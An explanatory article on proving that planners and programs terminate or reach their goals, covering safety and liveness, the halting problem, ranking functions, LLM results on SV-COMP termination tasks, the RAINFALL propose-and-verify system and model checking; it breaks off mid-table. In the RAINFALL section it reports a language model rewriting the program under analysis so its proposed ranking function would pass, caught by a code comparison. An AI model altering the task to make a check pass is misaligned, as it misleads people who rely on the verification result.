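# Proving that an AI planner or reasoning system finishes its task: methods, guarantees and limits

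## What it means for a planner to finish, and what can be proved about it

A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and computes a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from that situation to the goal. A reasoning system is a related kind of program that starts from facts and rules and derives new conclusions until it can answer a question or has nothing left to derive. Space agencies use planners to schedule spacecraft operations, and warehouses use them to move robots. Programs built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now also make and carry out their own plans.

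Any of these programs can fail to finish. A search for a plan may go on forever. A robot may carry out its plan and end up in the wrong place, or move between the same two rooms until its battery runs out. Testing catches some of these failures, but only in the runs that somebody tried. Formal methods use a mathematical proof, or an exhaustive check of a model, to cover every run that the model allows. How useful such a proof is depends on exactly what it proves, and "it finishes" is imprecise because a program can stop without succeeding.

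### A delivery robot with four states

A robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to an office. The parcel stays on board all the way, so only the robot's position matters. The four possible positions, called states, are Depot, Corridor, Office and Stairwell. The goal is Office, where somebody can lift the parcel off. The robot can take the following steps.

- From Depot the robot can drive out into Corridor.
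- From Corridor it can try the office door. If the door is open it arrives in Office; if the door is shut it is still in Corridor. It can also turn back to Depot, or roll down a step into Stairwell.
- From Office it can drive back into Corridor.
- From Stairwell it can go nowhere, because it cannot climb.

A transition system consists of states and the steps allowed between them. A run is one path through the system from the starting state. It may go on forever, or it may stop because the controller switches the robot off or because no further step is possible.

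The obvious plan is to drive out and then enter the office. This works if the door is open, but if the door is shut, the plan ends with the robot still in the corridor. A policy is more robust because it gives the next action for each state instead of a fixed sequence. Here, the policy is to drive out in Depot, try the door in Corridor, and switch off in Office. A robot following this policy tries a shut door again, but it can now fail in a new way, by trying forever if the door never opens.

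The planner, which computes the plan or policy, and the controller, which carries it out, are separate programs. Either can stop or run forever, and a proof about one does not apply to the other.

### Five claims that "it finishes" may stand for

"The system finishes its task" can mean at least five different things. A system satisfies one of these claims only if all its runs do, so a single run that violates the claim refutes it. For each claim, the table gives a run that satisfies it but violates another, with the step bound N set to 3.

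| Claim | A run that satisfies it | What the same run violates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system stops | Depot, Corridor, Stairwell, end | Claims 2 and 3: the robot is stuck, short of the office |
| 2. It never gets stuck | Depot, Corridor, Depot, Corridor, and so on for ever | Claims 1 and 3: it neither stops nor arrives |
| 3. It reaches the goal | Depot, Corridor, Corridor, Corridor, Office, end | Claim 4: it needed four steps |
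| 4. It reaches the goal within N steps | Depot, Corridor, Office, Corridor, Office, and so on for ever | Claim 1: it never stops |
| 5. When it answers "no plan exists", that is true | The robot starts in Stairwell, the planner correctly reports that no plan exists, and the robot stays where it is | Claim 3: the robot never reaches the office |

Claim 1 is termination: every run ends after finitely many steps, whatever the result. A robot stuck at the bottom of a stairwell has ended its run in a deadlock, a state short of the goal in which no further step is possible. A robot that shuttles forever between depot and corridor is in a livelock, a run that never stops and never reaches the goal. Livelock is harder to spot from outside, because the robot is moving and every move is legal. The sensible policy of retrying the door also produces a livelock if the door stays shut. Ruling that out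 requires a fairness assumption, roughly that a door which can open will eventually open.

Claim 4 implies claim 3, but neither implies claim 1. A controller with a faulty arrival sensor can deliver the parcel in two steps and then drive in and out of the office forever. That is a bug if the robot has only one delivery to make, but the owner of a robot that serves the office all day wants it to run forever, so termination is the wrong property to prove for that robot.

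The fifth claim is about the planner's answer, and it can fail even when the planner stops promptly. Suppose that the corridor is farther from the office, in a straight line, than the depot is, and that the planner saves time by considering only steps that bring the robot closer to the office. The only step available from Depot leads to Corridor, so the planner discards it. With nothing left to try, the planner stops and reports that no plan exists, although there is a two-step plan.

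Fast Downward is a widely used system for classical planning, in which every action has a predictable outcome. As Green explains in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, it searches forward through the possible states of the world. Trappmann (2021), in *Newbe question about searches*, asked its mailing list about a sliding-block puzzle that he knew could be solved in fewer than 80 steps. Fast Downward's best plan had 112 steps, yet several of its searches had printed "Completely explored state space -- no solution!" Malte Helmert, who wrote the original paper on the system, replied that the configuration runs several search methods in turn, each for a limited time. Once one has found a plan, the later ones look only for better plans, and many of them cannot guarantee to find the best. The message therefore showed only that one method had found nothing better. The numerical exit code of those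 searches correctly indicated that they had stopped without finding a solution.

Fast Downward's developers returned to the message in February 2026, in gabi's *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness* (2026), an entry in the planner's issue tracker. One of them pointed out that the message is incorrect for an incomplete configuration, meaning one that may skip parts of the state space. Another suggested replacing it with three messages: the search ended without finding a solution; no solution exists; no solution exists within a given cost bound. For the tests, they altered a small block-stacking problem so that it had no solution. A*, a standard search method that skips nothing in the configuration they chose, should report that the problem is unsolvable. A hill-climbing search should report only that it found no solution, because it has not established that none exists.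 The code that makes this distinction was still awaiting review in late February.

### Safety, liveness and a notation for both

The five claims cannot all be proved in the same way. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the formal definitions that explain why. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states. If a run ends, its last state is repeated forever, so the same definition covers runs that end and runs that don't. A property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

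A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens. Write σ for an infinite run, σᵢ for its first i states, and β for an infinite continuation. Then P is a safety property if the following holds for every σ:

if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

In words: any run that breaks the property breaks it at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. Here α is any finite opening stretch of a run:

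for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

With a liveness property, the good thing may still happen however badly the run has gone so far. In *Quantitative safety and liveness*, Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac (2023) classify properties by whether someone can falsify them by watching a finite part of the run. Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock as a safety property and termination as a liveness property, so claims 1 and 2 belong to different classes.

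Claim 3, "it eventually reaches the office", is a liveness property, even though the robot will never reach the office after Depot, Corridor, Stairwell. The definition lets β be any sequence of states, including sequences that this robot cannot perform, so those three states can still be followed by the office. We learn that a particular system violates the claim from the system's model. Here, the map of the building rules out a later arrival because it contains no step out of the stairwell.

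Temporal logic gives a compact way to write such claims. Pnueli proposed it, as Manolios and Trefler note, for specifying and verifying reactive systems, programs that keep responding to their surroundings instead of computing one result. Two operators do most of the work. G means "at every point from now on", and F means "now or at some later point". With ¬ for "not" and → for "implies", the claims about the robot become:

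- F stopped: the run ends at some point.
- G ¬stuck: the robot is never in a deadlock.
- F goal: the robot reaches the office at some point.
- F≤N goal: the robot reaches the office after at most N steps.
- G(request → F response): whenever a request comes in, a response follows at some later point.

The last formula suits the robot that works all day. The F inside the G applies anew to each request, so a robot that delivers the first parcel and ignores the second violates the formula. The formula is also a liveness property, because an outstanding request can always be met later.

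A claim that a planner will reach its goal within N steps is a safety property, while a claim that it will reach the goal eventually is a liveness property. Suppose a robot's goal is to be in the office. The bounded claim, F≤3 goal, is false if an observer watches the robot take three steps without being in the office, whatever happens afterwards. The unbounded claim, F goal, could still be true, because the next attempt at the door may succeed. However long the robot has been in the corridor, no finite observation can refute it. The bounded claim is therefore the stronger of the two. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed the same shift for clock time. A response that must come eventually is a classical liveness property, while a response that must come within a certain time has many characteristics of safety. He traced the difference to the fact that time itself keeps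 advancing.

The bounded claim requires someone to specify N. If the door always opens eventually but may stay shut for any number of attempts, F goal is true but F≤N goal is false for every N.

Claim 5 belongs with safety. The bad event is a printed answer that is false, and once the planner has printed it nothing undoes it. A planner that searches for ever and prints nothing therefore satisfies claim 5 perfectly. The same gap appears in the older notion of partial correctness, which forbids a program to stop with a wrong result and does not require it to stop. Total correctness adds termination. For the robot with a single delivery to make, total correctness reads

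G(stopped → goal) ∧ F stopped,

where ∧ means "and". The first half forbids the robot to stop anywhere but the office, and the second half requires it to stop. Alpern and Schneider proved that such a split is always available: every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Safety and liveness need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. "The robot is not in the stairwell" is an invariant of the policy that only tries the door. An invariant cannot show that the robot reaches its goal, because a robot that keeps shuttling between the depot and the corridor also satisfies this one. A liveness proof must show progress, typically with a quantity that decreases during the run and cannot decrease forever.

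### The program that no checker can judge

No tool can determine, for every program, whether it stops. This result, known as the undecidability of the halting problem, goes back to Alan Turing's work of the 1930s. Strachey (1965) gave the following short version of the argument in a letter to *The Computer Journal*.

1. Suppose that somebody has written a routine T that takes any program R, always returns an answer, and is always right: true if R stops when run, false if R does not.
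2. Write a program P that begins by calling T on P itself. If T returns true, P goes back to its beginning and repeats. If T returns false, P stops.
3. If T returns true for P, then P loops for ever, and T was wrong. If T returns false, then P stops at once, and T was wrong again.
4. Hence no routine T has the properties supposed in the first step.

The proof holds even though P is a contrived program that no one would use to control a robot, because T was supposed to be right about every program, and a single exception disproves that.

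The same construction rules out a general checker for the other claims. Suppose a checker could decide, for any controller, whether it ever sends the command to enter the office. For any program A, we can build a controller that first runs A with its outputs disconnected and then sends the command. This controller sends the command if and only if A stops. The checker could therefore decide whether A stops, for any A, which is impossible.

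Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can tell from a program whether the set of numbers it lists has a given property, if some of the sets that programs can list have that property and others lack it. This result, known as Rice's theorem, is usually read as covering any question about what a program computes, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. It does not cover questions about how the program is written, such as whether its text contains a loop, which is easy to check.

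### Proofs that remain possible

Both theorems rule out only an algorithm that always answers and is right about every program. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* disputes the common misreading that nobody can tell whether a program will halt before running it. Anybody can tell that the three-line controller that drives out, enters the office and switches off will halt. Rice himself remarked that there will be "special methods for particular functions". When writers on AI alignment appeal to undecidability, the theorems still rule out only the general algorithm.

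One way forward is to build a termination prover that reports "stops" only when it has found a proof, and may otherwise report "unknown". Strachey's program P does not rule out such a prover, because "unknown" is a permitted answer about P. A prover that always reported "unknown" would be useless, so its value depends on how rarely it does so for programs that people actually write. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes a prover that can handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines, including nested loops and pointers. They tried it on device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. An article in Communications of the ACM on their later work notes that they do not claim to have solved the halting problem.

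Another way is to restrict the language. If every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts, and programs have no other way to repeat, then every program in the language stops. Claim 1 then needs no further proof, but the other claims still do. At the end of his paper, Rice extended his theorem to functions that always return a value, and even to the primitive recursive functions, which are those that such loops can compute. For a single input, we can run the program, wait for it to stop, and check the output. But when there are infinitely many inputs, it is undecidable whether a program produces a given output on at least one of them. A language can therefore guarantee that every controller stops without settling whether some order sends the robot to the wrong office.

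Classical planning languages restrict much more than loops. In the propositional form that Fast Downward reads, the world is described by a finite list of facts, each either true or false. The number of states is therefore finite, and whether a finite-state system halts can always be decided. If a system with n states always takes the same step from the same state and has not stopped after n steps, it must have visited some state twice and will repeat the same cycle forever. If the outcome of a step is uncertain, as with the office door, a checker can follow every branch and record the states it has already reached. The delivery robot has four states and six steps between them, so a reader can check all five claims by hand.

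A decidable problem can still be infeasible to solve. Every additional true-or-false fact doubles the number of possible states. A robot whose model tracks 300 such facts, which is not many for a building with doors, lifts, parcels and other robots, has up to 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10⁸⁰ atoms. *the halting problem has nothing to do with computers* (2019) points out that physical computers have finite memory, so halting is trivially decidable for every program that runs on one, but that this doesn't help because the calculation may be far beyond any machine. It also notes that people solve instances of undecidable problems in practice. Designers therefore can't rely on decidability to judge how hard a given proof will be.

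To be practical for a large system, a proof must avoid checking the states one at a time. The classic way to prove termination is with a ranking function, a measure of the state that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever.

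## Ranking functions: proving that a loop must stop

Suppose the delivery robot may try the office door at most five times. The number of tries left is a whole number that falls by one with each try and cannot go below zero, so the robot must eventually stop trying. Ranking functions generalise this argument, which covers every run, however the door behaves, and would work just as well with a limit of five billion.

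The argument relies on a well-founded order, which is one with no infinite descending chain a₀ > a₁ > a₂ > … . The natural numbers are well-founded, because a chain that starts at k has at most k further members. The integers and the positive fractions are not well-founded. The integers contain the infinite chain 0 > −1 > −2 > …, and a robot whose distance to a door is a positive fraction can halve that distance at every step without ever arriving.

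Let S be the set of states of a system and W a set with a well-founded order. A function ρ from S to W is a ranking function if

ρ(s) > ρ(s′) for every step s → s′ that the system can take from a reachable state.

The proof that such a system terminates takes three lines.

1. Suppose that ρ is a ranking function and that some run s₀, s₁, s₂, … never ends.
2. Then ρ(s₀) > ρ(s₁) > ρ(s₂) > … is an infinite descending chain in W.
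3. W has no such chain, so every run ends.

Alan Turing used ranking functions in 1949, in a talk on how to check a large program, and Robert Floyd popularised them in 1967. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs*, a survey by Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine (2025), adds the converse, that every system that terminates has a ranking function. If a system terminates, its states can be ordered by placing s above s′ whenever the system can get from s to s′. This order is well-founded because no run is endless, so the function that maps each state to itself is a ranking function. Searching for a ranking function of any kind is therefore as hard as deciding termination, which no algorithm can do for all programs, so tools have to search within a restricted class of functions.

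The robot that retries the door without limit has no ranking function. One of its possible steps leads from Corridor back to Corridor, and no function can satisfy ρ(Corridor) > ρ(Corridor). This is the right outcome, because the door may stay shut. (A probabilistic version of ranking functions covers doors that open with a known chance at each try.)

### A loop that stops but has no step bound

Some loops need more than a counter. In this one, the program is free to choose either branch each time round:

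    while x > 0 and y > 0:
        either   x := x − 1  and  y := any natural number
        or       y := y − 1

We can read x as the number of parcels the robot still has to deliver, and y as the number of tries it has left for the current parcel. A failed try lowers y. A delivery lowers x and resets y to the next parcel's allowance of tries, which the customer may set as high as they like.

The pair (x, y) is a ranking function under lexicographic order, which compares pairs the way a dictionary compares words: (a, b) > (a′, b′) if a > a′, or if a = a′ and b > b′. A delivery takes (x, y) to (x − 1, m), which is lower whatever m is, because the first number has gone down. A failed try takes (x, y) to (x, y − 1), which is lower because the first number is unchanged and the second has gone down. Neither number is a ranking function by itself, since x stays the same after a failed try and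 y can increase after a delivery. The sum x + y isn't one either, because a delivery can increase it too.

We must still check that the order is well-founded. In a descending chain of pairs of natural numbers, the first number never rises, so it can fall only finitely many times. Once the first number stops falling, the second must fall at every step, which it can also do only finitely many times. Every run of the loop therefore ends.

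The loop always stops, but its starting values may not limit how many steps it takes. Suppose a run starts with x = 2 and y = 1. The robot delivers a parcel, the customer sets the new allowance to m, and m tries fail, which makes m + 1 steps. For any proposed bound B, choosing m = B gives a run of B + 1 steps, so this start has no bound. The same is true of every start with x at least 2 and y at least 1. In the notation of temporal logic, F stopped is true of this loop, although F≤N stopped is false for every N.

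The example also shows why the definition allows orders other than the natural numbers. If a ranking function started at the natural number k, the run could take at most k steps, but we have just seen that no such limit exists.

If y reaches 0 while x is still positive, the loop stops with parcels on board, so proving that it stops doesn't prove that the robot succeeds. To prove success as well, we would need an invariant that rules out stopping in such a state, and this loop has none.

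### How tools search for a ranking function

The most common approach is to fix the form of the function and let a constraint solver fill in the numbers. Take a loop from the survey, with a prime marking the value after one iteration:

while x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1: x′ ≤ x − y, y′ ≥ y.

The template is ρ = a·x + b·y + c, with a, b and c unknown. For every iteration that the loop permits, ρ must be at least 0 before the iteration and fall by at least 1 during it. Each condition covers infinitely many values of x and y, so a solver cannot check them one by one. By Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, a linear inequality follows from a consistent set of others exactly when we can derive it by multiplying them by non-negative numbers, adding them up and, if necessary, loosening the constant. The multipliers join a, b and c as unknowns, and the search becomes a linear program,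 which standard software solves efficiently.

For this loop the solver can return a = 1 and b = c = 0, so the ranking function is x. This works because adding x′ ≤ x − y to y ≥ 1, as the multipliers specify, yields x′ ≤ x − 1. For a loop with rational variables and a single path through its body, this method finds a linear ranking function in polynomial time whenever one exists. For integer variables, deciding whether one exists is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known and most researchers expect none.

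Often the measure decreases only because of a condition that held when the loop began. Suppose the guard is just x ≥ 0 and each iteration sets x′ ≤ x − y and y′ ≥ y + 1. x can grow if y starts out very negative, but if y starts at 1, then y ≥ 1 is an invariant and x is a ranking function again. A tool can look for the invariant and the ranking function together, as Ben-Amram and colleagues explain, but the constraints then contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear.

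A linear template can also be too narrow. The loop "while x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and x ≥ y, double x and triple y" always stops, because y eventually overtakes x, yet it has no linear ranking function. It does have a nonlinear ranking function, the logarithm of x/y to base 1.5, which is at least 0 while x ≥ y and falls by exactly 1 on each iteration.

Tools therefore also try templates with several components. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use this example:

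while x > 0: x := x − y, then y := y + 1.

Starting from x = 3 and y = −2, x rises and then falls, taking the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 0. A linear function a·x + b·y + c changes by an amount that depends on y, so if a is not zero, it falls for some values of y but not for others. If a is zero, the function depends on y alone and eventually goes below zero while the loop is still running. The pair (−y, x) works as a multiphase ranking function. The component −y falls until it is negative, and from then on x falls at every iteration. The pair is not a lexicographic ranking function, because −y keeps falling below zero while the loop is still running, and a lexicographic ranking function allows no negative component during that time.

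Putting several measures in order of priority can be hard for a program with many branches and nested loops. In 2004 Podelski and Rybalchenko published a method that doesn't need such an order. In its simplest form, their condition is that for any two moments in a run, at least one measure from a fixed finite list is lower at the later moment. In the parcel loop, the measures are x and y. If the robot made a delivery between the two moments, x is lower, and otherwise y is lower.

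The check must compare moments any distance apart, not just consecutive ones. When the robot shuttles between Depot and Corridor, each step lowers its distance to one of the two rooms, but after two steps it is back where it started and neither distance is lower. Checking only consecutive moments would therefore miss this livelock.

The proof uses Ramsey's theorem. Suppose that a run never ends, and colour each pair of moments according to a measure that fell between them. There are infinitely many moments and only finitely many colours, so some infinite set of moments has the same colour for every pair. Along those moments a single measure falls forever, which is impossible. The prover that Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko tried on device drivers relies on this argument. It finds a measure for one cycle through the program, checks whether the measures found so far cover every pair of moments,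 and if not, repeats the process for a cycle they miss.

### Evidence that a loop never stops

*PaSTTeL* (2026) points out that the absence of a linear ranking function does not imply that a program runs forever, and that failure to find evidence of an endless run does not imply that it stops. A claim of non-termination therefore needs its own proof. The paper introduces a tool that searches for both kinds of proof in parallel.

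The simplest proof that a program can run forever is a state that it can reach and then return to. The resulting run is shaped like a lasso, with a stretch of steps leading to a cycle that can repeat forever. Some endless runs never visit the same state twice, and for these a tool can use a recurrent set. This is a set of states that the program can reach, each with at least one step that stays in the set, so the program can keep running without leaving it. For the retrying robot, Corridor alone is a recurrent set.

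*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C loop that subtracts 2 from x as long as x is not 0. Since x is an unsigned integer, it cannot be negative, and subtracting 2 from 1 wraps round to the largest value x can hold. The odd numbers form a recurrent set because the loop continues whenever x is odd, and subtracting 2 keeps x odd, even when it wraps. If x is a 32-bit integer that starts at 1, it returns to 1 only after about two billion iterations, so a tester waiting for a repeated state could easily give up too early.

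### Whole numbers, fractions and 32-bit words

The kind of number a program uses can determine whether it stops. Consider the loop "while i is at most n, add 1 to i". On the mathematical integers, n − i is a ranking function because it is at least 0 whenever the loop runs and falls by 1 each time. The largest unsigned 32-bit integer, however, is 2³² − 1. If i and n are of this type and n has that value, the test "i is at most n" is always true, so the loop never stops. When i reaches the maximum, adding 1 takes it back to 0, and n − i jumps from 0 to 2³² − 1. The loop still stops for every smaller n.

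Wrapping can also end a loop that would otherwise run forever. If i starts at 1, the loop "while i is greater than 0, add 1 to i" never stops on the integers, but on unsigned 32-bit numbers i eventually wraps to 0 and the loop ends.

A loop can stop for all integer inputs but run forever on some fractions. Ben-Amram and colleagues discuss a loop that runs while x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, leaves x₁ unchanged, and replaces x₂ with x₂ − 2x₁ + 1. On the integers, the guard forces x₁ to be at least 1, so x₁ + x₂ falls by at least 1 each time and the loop stops. If both variables start at ½, x₂ becomes ½ − 1 + 1 = ½, so nothing changes and the loop never stops.

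A termination proof holds only for the arithmetic in its model. The methods in the survey assume integers, fractions or real numbers of unlimited size and precision. They do not cover machine integers or floating-point rounding. An engineer who proves under that assumption that a robot's control loop stops still has to show that none of the loop's counters overflow.

### Asking a language model for the verdict

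Large language models can predict from a program's code whether it stops, without searching for a ranking function. The standard test material comes from SV-COMP, an annual competition in which verification tools analyse a shared collection of programs. The 2025 edition had 33,353 tasks in C, according to *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025).

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave several models the 2,328 C programs from that edition's termination category, about two thirds of which terminate on every input. They kept the competition's scoring:

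- A correct "terminates" earns 2 points.
- A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point, provided that the answer includes a valid witness, a graph that traces an endless path through the program.
- "Unknown" earns nothing, and neither does a correct "does not terminate" with an invalid witness.
- A wrong "does not terminate" costs 16 points.
- A wrong "terminates" costs 32.

With these penalties, a "terminates" verdict gains points on average only if it is right more than 16 times in 17, or about 94%. The same threshold applies to "does not terminate" with a valid witness. Sultan and colleagues therefore also scored a voting scheme. They drew ten answers per program and kept the verdict only if no two answers conflicted; otherwise they recorded "unknown".

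| System | Score, one answer | Score, ten answers that must agree | Correct non-termination verdicts with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON (verification tool) | 3,685 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| UAutomizer (verification tool) | 3,334 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

The maximum score was 4,079. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between the competition's winner, PROTON, and its runner-up, UAutomizer. With single answers, both scored below UAutomizer. The comparison is rough because the tools had 15 minutes of processor time per program, while the models ran on different hardware at a different cost.

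The witness column is more informative about whether the models can prove their answers. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that a program does not terminate, about 41% of their witnesses passed the check. Most of the rejected graphs were well formed but did not describe an endless run that the validator could confirm. Sultan and colleagues used UAutomizer as their only validator, but the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, so the share of valid witnesses may be somewhat higher. They also tried an easier format, in which the model writes a formula for the inputs that make the program run forever. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a formula equivalent to a human annotator's 87% of the time at the first attempt, compared with 80% for a valid graph. On 40 programs with products and squares, its success rate for formulas fell to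 77%.

The models earned the 2 points for "terminates" without supplying a proof, so that verdict from GPT-5 doesn't guarantee that the program stops, even when ten answers agree. The good scores show that agreement is often reliable evidence, but ten samples from one model can share the same mistake. The competition hasn't required checked termination proofs from verification tools either. Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* that tools could submit termination proofs in a new format in the 2026 edition, but validators checked them only as a demonstration and the results did not count towards the score. Even a conventional tool's "terminates" isn't always a proof. According to Sultan and colleagues, PROTON soundly detects non-termination but falls back on "high-confidence termination checks" to conclude that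 a program terminates. PROTON won the category again in 2026, ahead of UAutomizer and AProVE (SV-COMP, 2026).

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025. In May 2026, Bayer and colleagues tested 14 models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.7, on 500 C tasks, 100 of them about termination. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.3% of the tasks where the property held and 92.0% of those where it failed. These figures pool termination with four other properties, such as memory safety, and the models again gave verdicts without witnesses, so the results don't show whether the gap between verdict and proof has narrowed. Longer programs were still harder, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 77.7% of the violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines. The models also confused claims about all inputs with claims about some input, mainly in termination tasks. On the loop that subtracts 2, Mistral Large 3's answer mentioned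 that the number wraps round but still concluded that it must reach zero at some point.

### Letting the model propose and a verifier check

A language model is more useful for proofs if nobody has to trust its answer. In October 2026, Li and colleagues described RAINFALL, a system in which a model proposes a ranking function and UAutomizer checks it. RAINFALL handles C programs with a single loop.

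1. RAINFALL marks four places in the program: before the loop, at the start of its body, and two at the end of its body.
2. The model fills these places with extra variables that record the rank before and after each iteration, and with assertions that the rank has fallen, that it was not negative before the iteration, and that the loop ends once it is negative.
3. RAINFALL checks that the model has left the original code unchanged and that no required assertion is missing.
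4. UAutomizer tries to prove that no run can ever violate an assertion.
5. If a check fails, RAINFALL sends the model the reason, with a counterexample if there is one, and asks again, up to six queries in all.

The assertions turn a liveness property, that the loop eventually stops, into a safety property, that every iteration lowers the rank. A single iteration that doesn't lower the rank refutes the safety property.

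Li and colleagues give examples of errors the model can make on the loop that subtracts y from x and adds 1 to y. In one, the model changes the line x = x − y to x = x − 1, which makes x a valid ranking function for the altered program but not for the original. Comparison with the original code catches this. In another, the model omits the assertion that x falls in the second phase, and the check for missing assertions catches the omission. In a third, it proposes the pair (−y, x − 2). UAutomizer finds a counterexample starting from x = 1 and y = 1, where both components are already negative but the loop still has another iteration to run. Given the counterexample, the model replaces x − 2 with x, and the proof succeeds.

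A wrong proposal wastes time but does no other harm, because RAINFALL reports "terminates" only after all the checks have passed. If the model runs out of attempts, RAINFALL reports "unknown". The guarantee depends on UAutomizer and on the code that compares the programs and inspects the assertions, not on how the model came up with its proposal.

RAINFALL, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved termination for 333 of 358 terminating C programs, or 93%, and needed only one query for 302 of them. LOOPY proved 314, PROTON 311, and UAutomizer alone 283. LOOPY is an older system that also gets ranking functions from a language model but doesn't feed the verifier's findings back to it. RAINFALL and PROTON together covered 346 programs. The programs come from public collections that may have been in the model's training data. That could inflate the success rate, but it can't make an invalid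 proof pass the checks.

The number of proofs RAINFALL finds depends on the model it uses. On a subset of 170 programs, it found 163 proofs with GPT-5.5, 161 with DeepSeek, 160 with Claude Opus 4.7 and only 138 with Qwen-Plus. Li and colleagues leave integer overflow to a separate check, as much earlier work does, so a RAINFALL proof does not by itself rule out the possibility that overflow keeps a loop such as "while i is at most n" running forever.

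With DeepSeek, RAINFALL failed on nine of the 170 programs. For three of them, DeepSeek had already proposed a correct ranking function, and UAutomizer confirmed it once Li and colleagues raised the time limit for each check from 60 to 600 seconds.

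## Model checking: proving that a policy reaches its goal

A robot that retries the office door without limit has no ranking function, because trying a shut door can leave the robot where it was. Model checking can reveal more about such a robot by automatically checking every run of a model against a property. It takes a finite transition system and a property such as "every run reaches the office", and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates it.

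### Working backwards from the goal

Fix a policy, so that every state has a definite set of possible successors. The following procedure decides whether every run reaches the goal.

1. Start with a set D that contains only the goal states.
2. Add every state that has at least one successor and whose successors are all in D already.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing more.
4. Answer yes if the starting state is in D, and no otherwise.

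The final D is a fixpoint, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged. Every round except the last adds at least one state, so the procedure always stops.

Suppose that the office door always opens by the third try. The state must then include the number of failed tries, so Corridor becomes three states, with zero, one and two failures. D starts with only Office. The first round adds the state with two failures, because the next try must succeed. The second round adds the state with one failure, whose successors are Office and the state just added. The third adds the state with no failures, and the fourth adds Depot. Every run therefore reaches the office in at most four steps.

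The round in which a state enters D is a ranking function, since every step leads to a state that entered earlier. On a finite model, the procedure therefore computes a ranking function, so nobody has to guess one. It also shows that if a policy reaches the goal on every run of a model with n states, it does so within n − 1 steps.

Without the guarantee about the third try, Corridor is a single state whose successors are Office and Corridor itself. Corridor can be added to D only if it is already there, so D never grows beyond Office and the answer is no.

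A forward search gives the same answer. Starting from Depot, the checker explores the states that the policy can reach without passing through the goal, and looks for a dead end or a cycle among them. The two methods agree because every state outside the final D either has no successor or has at least one successor that is also outside D. Repeatedly moving to such a successor never leads to the goal, and because there are finitely many states, the walk must eventually reach a dead end or repeat a state. For the retrying robot, the search finds the step from Corridor back to Corridor, so the counterexample is a lasso that runs from Depot to Corridor and stays there forever. SPIN, a model checker that engineers have used on spacecraft software, searches for cycles in this way.

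### Weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions

A planner has to find a policy as well as check it, and a backward search can do both. The usual setting is fully observable non-deterministic planning, or FOND planning. An action may have several outcomes, the model does not say which one will occur, and the controller sees the resulting state before it chooses the next action. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguished three kinds of solution:

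- A policy is a weak solution if at least one of its runs reaches the goal.
- It is a strong solution if all its runs reach the goal.
- It is a strong cyclic solution if, from every state that the policy can lead to, the policy can still reach the goal.

They gave an algorithm for each kind, proved that the algorithms are correct and find a solution whenever one exists, and built them into a planner called MBP.

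The algorithm for strong solutions adds a choice of action to the backward procedure. A state enters D if it has an action whose outcomes are all in D. In Rintanen's lecture slides, the planner first uses this procedure to compute each state's distance from the goal, then picks an action for each state that lowers the distance by at least 1. For weak solutions, an action needs only one outcome in D.

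*Planning Based on Model Checking* (Nau, 2012), a set of slides prepared for a planning textbook, shows the difference between the weak and strong algorithms with a robot that has to get from location 1 to location 4. The robot can try to go there directly, which may not work, or go through location 2, from which it may end up at either 3 or 5. The weak algorithm accepts the direct move after one round. The strong algorithm needs three rounds and returns the longer route, with an action for location 5 in case the robot ends up there.

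Strong cyclic solutions need two nested loops. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in *Principles of AI Planning*, describe the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Let C, the set of candidates, contain every state.
2. Let W contain the goal states. Add any state that has an action with at least one outcome in W and all its outcomes in C. Repeat until W stops growing.
3. If W is smaller than C, replace C with W and return to step 2.
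4. Otherwise stop. A strong cyclic solution exists if the starting state is in C.

If C exists, the planner assigns each state in C an action that always keeps the robot in C and may bring it closer to the goal. Progress only has to be possible here, whereas a strong solution must make progress whatever the outcome.

### A door that may stay shut, and a door that may jam

In the original model of the delivery robot, trying the door is the only action that can lead to Office, but it can also leave the robot in Corridor, so no strong solution exists. Retrying the door is a strong cyclic solution, because the next try can always succeed.

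In a second model, pushing the door has a third possible outcome, in which the lock breaks and jams the door for good. The robot is then in a new state, Jammed, where it can keep pushing but will never get through. The table shows how the strong cyclic algorithm runs on both models.

| Model | Candidates C at the start of the round | W at the end of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Door may stay shut, round 1 | Depot, Corridor, Office, Stairwell | Office, Corridor, Depot |
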